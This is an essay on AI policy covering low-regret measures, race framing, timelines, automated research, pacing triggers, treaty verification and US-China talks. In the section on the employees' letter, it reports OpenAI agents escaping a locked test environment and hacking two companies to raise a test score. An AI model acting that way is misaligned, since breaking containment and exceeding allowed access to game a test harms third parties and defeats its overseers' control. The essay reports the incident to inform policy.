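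Most other experiments use the general public. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), GovAI, an AI governance research group, randomly gave Americans different arguments about an arms race with China. It concluded that warning people about the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. It also noted the concern that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tensions, and called for research on how accurate information affects opinion.

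*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Participants judged invented policies whose features varied at random, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety held in every country. This is encouraging for advisers who argue that countries share the risk of accidents, but the respondents didn't have to pay for the policies or justify the loss of a factory to constituents.

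Experiments on the public are probably a reasonable first guide to what politicians will like, but a poor one for secret or military subjects. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a comparison of 162 experimental effects, in which elites and the public didn't differ in the direction of their response in more than 98 per cent of cases, or in its size in almost 90 per cent. Nuclear weapons are an exception, with fairly large gaps in some studies, so the paper repeated its experiment on automated nuclear systems with 117 British members of parliament in October 2024.

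There is also little research on officials' opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study also surveyed local officials, and its 690 respondents' approval varied widely between uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery.

The biggest gaps in this literature are where low-regret strategies need evidence. No experiment tests whether calling a measure "no-regret" makes a minister more likely to fund it. None compares ministries or includes Chinese or European Union officials. The studies measure survey answers and clicks, so they also don't show whether an argument changes a law or a budget.

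Part of the reason is that national parliaments are too small for experiments to reliably detect modest differences between messages. If 10 per cent of offices respond to an ordinary message and 13 per cent to a better one, researchers need about 1,800 offices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No national parliament has 3,600 members. Researchers could still learn something by interviewing officials after real decisions, such as the June order, about which arguments they remembered.

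### Governments that underestimate AI

All of this assumes that someone in government is listening. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers badly underestimate how fast AI is progressing and how much it will affect them.

Leicht's main example is the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on imports of advanced chips. India was in the second tier. The European Union's members were split across tiers, which threatened any joint computing project. Leicht expected outrage or at least hard bargaining from national leaders, but saw little of either. The Trump administration later scrapped the rule, partly because it stood in the way of a deal with the United Arab Emirates, the one middle power that he thinks had negotiated seriously.

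This is one observer's impression, not a survey of ministers. It is also slightly out of date, because allied users have since lost access to two leading models overnight, and European leaders have held their first meeting on AI competitiveness. Leicht would probably answer that meetings prove little, since he judges governments by what they build. He thinks the leading powers plan five projects for every one that most middle powers announce.

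Leicht's argument is awkward for supporters of low-regret policy. He describes a strategy of seeking "cheap wins", measures that have little downside for a country but matter a lot if AI becomes very powerful. He thinks this strategy can't close the gap, because top leaders have to understand AI well enough to make difficult concessions in return for access.

A prime minister won't give up something valuable for chips without believing that the chips will matter. But some low-regret measures don't require that belief, and a few help create it. For example, if a government hires good AI specialists for ordinary work, such as buying hospital software, they can also explain the next export rule to the prime minister. These measures fail when they let leaders feel that they have dealt with AI.

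Who makes the case also matters. Leicht reports that many European policymakers became more suspicious after visits from the heads of AI companies, because they thought the visitors were selling something. He would rather have American foreign policy and security officials share what they know, and have local experts adapt the case to each country. American officials may be less welcome since June, when a US export order cut off allies' access. Britain, which Leicht considers unusually aware of AI progress, might now be a better choice.

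Arguing that Washington should help out of self-interest would work well in the State Department but badly in Beijing. Leicht points out that governments that don't understand how much they need American chips and models won't offer much for them, and might later accept Chinese infrastructure on bad terms.

### Common ground between rival camps

People who take AI very seriously also disagree about what to do, and a minister who hears two experts contradict each other may do nothing. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to redirect this argument. They say that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between competing powers to build that coexistence.

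A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese translation within weeks. Yuan (2026) writes in the centre's notice that its editors were most struck by the idea that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose its power of self-determination. So at least some Chinese scholars find this framing appealing. Officials may not, and each government can interpret it to suit itself. For example, an American hawk could argue that the United States has to win in order to protect its self-determination.

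Ministers will probably find agreement on practical steps more useful than agreement on principles. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint article by people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and people who expect gradual change. When both sides support a measure, a minister can fund it without deciding which side is right. Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach with their strategy of neither racing nor slowing down.

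### When a good argument does harm

Race language can win money for safety work and still make AI more dangerous. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. These beliefs, combined with the rivalry with China, led to a policy of limiting China's access to chips to hold it back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity makes each side less careful. An official who funds a testing institute to beat China also has a reason to skip the tests when China seems close. In a mild example, Trump's worry about America's edge delayed the June order.

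Max Scott, a former American diplomat, thinks describing AI development as a race may even weaken American leadership in the long run. In *Beyond the Space Race*, he argues that the moon race had a clear finish but AI progress doesn't, and that talk of winners and losers makes other countries fear domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites several other critics, including one who accuses China hawks of manufacturing the arms race.

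Refusing to mention China would also be a mistake, because American officials care about it and Chinese laboratories are close behind. An adviser can say that the American lead was about eight months in August and explain how uncertain that figure is. This is less exciting than a story about a race to dominance, but it lets the official judge how much a delay would matter.

Calling a measure "no-regret" can also hurt later proposals, because the finance ministry will trust the adviser less if the measure turns out to be expensive. The adviser should therefore state the measure's downsides along with its benefits. For pre-release testing, the adviser could say that a 30-day delay would use up at most an eighth of an eight-month lead. The adviser should also describe the future in which the policy looks worst, which for testing is one where AI progress stalls and the testers have little new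 to find.

Overclaiming about dates is just as risky. Kokotajlo puts the chance of expert-level AI by 2028 at 27 per cent. Even if that forecast is perfectly calibrated, someone who tells a minister that expert-level AI will arrive by 2028 has a 73 per cent chance of being wrong. If it doesn't arrive by then, a minister who planned around the date will have good reason to ignore the next warning.

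## When are low-regret steps not enough?

Policy measures that make sense at any date may be too weak if transformative AI is close, even though recommending only those measures spares an adviser the embarrassment of a failed forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had this worry about his own advice in *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025). He had been asking governments for outside testing of models, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040, but he thought they would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or in 2027.

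Clark then gave examples of stronger measures that a government would probably regret if the early date were wrong. Extreme security would slow AI companies down and make life unpleasant for their staff, who might later abandon the precautions. Compulsory testing by outsiders would add friction and risk a backlash like the one over California's SB 1047. Dramatic public warnings about a particular misuse could make people ignore later warnings if that misuse never happened, and might also give criminals ideas.

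Security and testing are on both of Clark's lists, so the choice is often how far to take a measure. Governments have been slow to adopt even the mild versions. In August 2026, a few months before Clark's earliest date, AI companies still couldn't stop the best state-backed hackers from stealing their models.

Let p be the probability that transformative AI is close, B the loss that a strong measure would prevent if it is, and C what the measure would waste if it isn't. The measure is worth taking if

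p × B > (1 − p) × C.

At Toby Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, B has to be more than four times C. C includes lost credibility, which can be its largest part. Suppose an alarm now would certainly work if AI is close, a false alarm would halve the chance that ministers heed the next one, and AI will arrive eventually. The expected gain from sounding the alarm now is then 0.2 × B, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × B, which is twice as large. Sounding it is worthwhile only if p is above a third. A warning that is explicit about uncertainty should do less damage if AI does not arrive in that time.

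Short timelines also leave less time to achieve anything. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much an effort could achieve in it. A government with one year left might be able to do very little, even if the stakes were high.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects the dilemma. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she argues that pausing frontier development indefinitely, until it is safe, makes sense on any timeline, so most changes in forecasts don't matter. But the case for such a pause depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If progress were about to level off anyway, a pause would give up some useful medicine and growth for little extra safety.

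Leicht argues almost the opposite in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He thinks it is too early to write specific policies for superintelligence, and that governments should first protect their ability to make good decisions later. To do that, they would prepare for job losses, share access to AI widely enough that no country feels cornered, and keep officials well informed. Leicht expects at least a few years between human-level AI and superintelligence, and he accepts that his argument doesn't suit people who expect a very rapid take-off.

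### How close is automated AI research?

Whether such a gap appears depends largely on automated AI research. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. Research takes engineering skill to write the code and run experiments, and research taste to decide which experiments are worth running. The length of engineering tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months.

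The evidence on taste is weaker. Findings from Anthropic covering eight months suggest that its models have quickly become good at open-ended tasks from its staff's work that require thinking of several approaches and choosing between them. In a separate project, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97 per cent. Two human researchers, a very small comparison group, improved it by 23 per cent in a similar amount of time.

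Whether automation is speeding up AI progress overall is less clear. In August, Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, which supports the company's account, though the estimate is not very precise.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to doubt that full automation would bring a sudden jump. Twice as many workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is nearly worthless. If the rate of progress rose with the square root of research effort, for example, a hundred times as much effort would make progress only ten times faster, though a year's progress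 would still take only about five weeks.

### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its model training. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

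The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. On the first day, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google and DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. So the letter had strong support among senior researchers, but it is poor evidence of what most employees think.

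The signatories also disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. This range of views made the letter possible, but it also means the signatures don't establish when anyone should slow down.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, considers the letter far too soft. He says that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it immediately. He thinks security measures and oversight will be useless once AI is improving itself, so society needs the option to stop before then.

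Critics on the other side fear that even preparing to slow down would lead to international tyranny, or suspect the companies of protecting their profits. The suspicion about profits is reasonable, since a company near the front could gain from limits that stop others from catching up. But profit doesn't fully explain the companies' position, because the leading companies would face the limits too. One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that Washington won't hand important decisions about a military technology to international bodies, and President Trump's opposition in November to global AI rules fits that prediction.

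By September the timing had become a practical question inside OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.)

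### Deciding in advance when to change course

The Institute for Progress would make pacing conditional on thresholds that experts set in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If AI crossed one, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff from that research to safety, defences or wider use of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. The Institute hopes thresholds will help opposing camps compromise, because someone who thinks AI will never cross a threshold gives up little by agreeing to it.

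In an adaptive plan, officials watch a signpost, a measurement that helps show which future is arriving, and agree on a trigger, the value at which an if-then commitment takes effect. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that many developers' safety policies already name AI that improves AI as a risk, and that British and American government testers check for related abilities.

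The trigger has to come well before the danger, because capabilities keep growing while the government responds. If a capability doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the trigger should be no higher than

danger level ÷ 2^(L/d).

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if capability doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% of the danger level | 63% |
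| 6 months | 55% | 25% |
| 12 months | 30% | 6% |

A slow government therefore has to act on much weaker evidence than a fast one, and it will have more false alarms. Some of the thresholds that Fist and colleagues offer as illustrations look too late by this standard, because the danger would already have arrived by the time they were met. Two examples are an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and someone using AI to make an effective biological weapon cheaply.

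Here is an invented example of a complete trigger for the United States:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How fast the best models, including unreleased ones, improve on a fixed set of tests |
| Threshold | Three times the average pace of 2023–2025 |
| Who measures | CAISI and an outside evaluator, separately, every quarter |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, within 14 days |
| Action | Each frontier developer moves a quarter of its research compute to safety, defence or customers |
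| End | After six months, unless the secretary publishes reasons to renew it |

The threshold is at the top of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic this autumn, so another estimate of "about twice as fast" wouldn't meet it. Requiring two measurements also reduces false alarms. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false reading each quarter, relying on one would give about a 34 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and requiring both would reduce that to about 4 per cent. However, if each measurement catches a real acceleration 80 per cent of the time, both will catch it only 64 per cent of the time. If the acceleration is real, waiting another quarter to confirm it would allow as much progress as nine months did at the old pace.

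Cutting developers' research compute by a quarter is also a weaker action than it sounds, because they would regain the lost compute in about two and a half months at the rate compute grows in Gan's model. A serious plan would need a second trigger for a larger cut.

Officials couldn't carry out this plan today. CAISI tests only the models companies volunteer, so a company could avoid the trigger by withholding its best model. Fist and colleagues would place CAISI staff inside the companies and raise its budget to at least $84 million a year. They point out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July escape. Congress would have to authorize the commerce secretary to order the cut, with the limits on emergency powers that critics wanted after June.

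### Why pacing needs verification

The United States could probably make the first cut alone, since it would lose two and a half months, less than a third of its eight-month lead. By the same estimate, halving research compute would shorten the lead by about six months, or three-quarters. Few presidents would accept that without a matching Chinese cut and a way to check it. Each side would gain from cheating if it expected the other to comply, and even a side that meant to comply would have to worry about the other cheating.

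| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-based reporting | Chips send secure reports about the code they are running | The owner may tamper with the chip |
| Re-running work | An inspector repeats a small random sample of the declared computing | It misses undeclared data centres |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI reads secret records, reports only whether anyone broke the deal, then wipes its memory | The other side may trick the AI |
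| Power metering | Patterns in electricity use suggest whether a site is training or running models | It gives only a rough picture |
| Intelligence | Satellites, infrared sensors, spies and chip sales records locate large data centres | It is hard to tell what the chips are doing |

If inspectors re-run a random share q of the declared jobs, their chance of catching at least one of k forbidden jobs is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Checking 1 per cent of jobs would catch a project of 300 forbidden jobs about 95 per cent of the time, but a project of ten only about 10 per cent. Spot checks are therefore much better at detecting large training runs than small experiments, and some automated research may consist of small experiments. Cheats could also move the work to a hidden site, so countries would need intelligence gathering as well.

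None of the technical methods is mature, and most don't have working prototypes. Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. They warn that without better methods, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, presumably because it is easier to check that a data centre is switched off than to check what it is computing.

One proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry. It would give researchers test hardware, fund prizes and coordinate a pilot data centre that outsiders could verify. In its most ambitious contest, each team would run a small cluster of chips under a mock treaty and could win money either by cheating undetected or by catching a cheat. This should be more informative than testing against engineers who want the system to work, because treaty inspectors will also face opponents who are trying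 to cheat.

An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is low-regret by the standards of national AI policy. But the consortium would come too late if the earliest forecasts are right. If governments need a deal before the technology is ready, Fist and colleagues think intelligence agencies will probably have to play a large role in verifying it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

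The September dialogue was part of trade talks. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said China and the United States held their first AI dialogue at the eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders' summit that followed produced the plan for an incident channel, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

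On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel has a signpost (a "serious incident") but no agreed threshold, responsible office or action.

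When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent insisted that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement.

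These results are real but modest. Fist and colleagues wanted the dialogue to produce shared guidelines on automated research and to start discussing which verification methods each side would accept. Neither government has announced progress on either goal. Shared guidelines have a precedent, since American and Chinese companies both signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

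### Which low-regret steps keep stronger action possible?

Low-regret measures can look equally harmless now and have opposite effects on what a government can do later.

| Step | Effect on stronger action later | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident reports | Easier | Triggers need measurements |
| Verification research | Easier | Rivals can check a deal |
| Secure model weights | Easier | A company that slows down is less likely to lose its lead to thieves |
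| Records of who buys AI chips | Easier | Inspectors know where to look |
| Adoption support | Mixed | More people understand AI, but rapid job losses could destabilise politics |
| More data centres | Mixed | More compute for safety and defence, but more investors who would lose from limits |
| Subsidies for frontier companies | Harder | The companies gain money and political influence |

Industry influence is the hardest of these effects to reverse. Brookings expects five American companies to invest $700 billion this year. A president who stopped even a tenth of that would be cancelling $70 billion of orders to chipmakers, builders and power companies. Nvidia, with White House support, has already had one chip measure removed from a defence bill. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter, but supporting a future option is far easier for a company than accepting a limit. Mowshowitz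 expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time, so pressure from inside the companies may weaken as the companies' influence on government grows.

A government can counter some of this by attaching conditions to its help while companies still want it. In return for a grant or a fast permit, a developer could agree to install power meters, keep records that inspectors can sample and follow any research thresholds that Congress later sets. Meters and record-keeping are probably cheap to include in a new data centre, but adding them to a finished one would mean renegotiating with an owner who no longer needs the permit.
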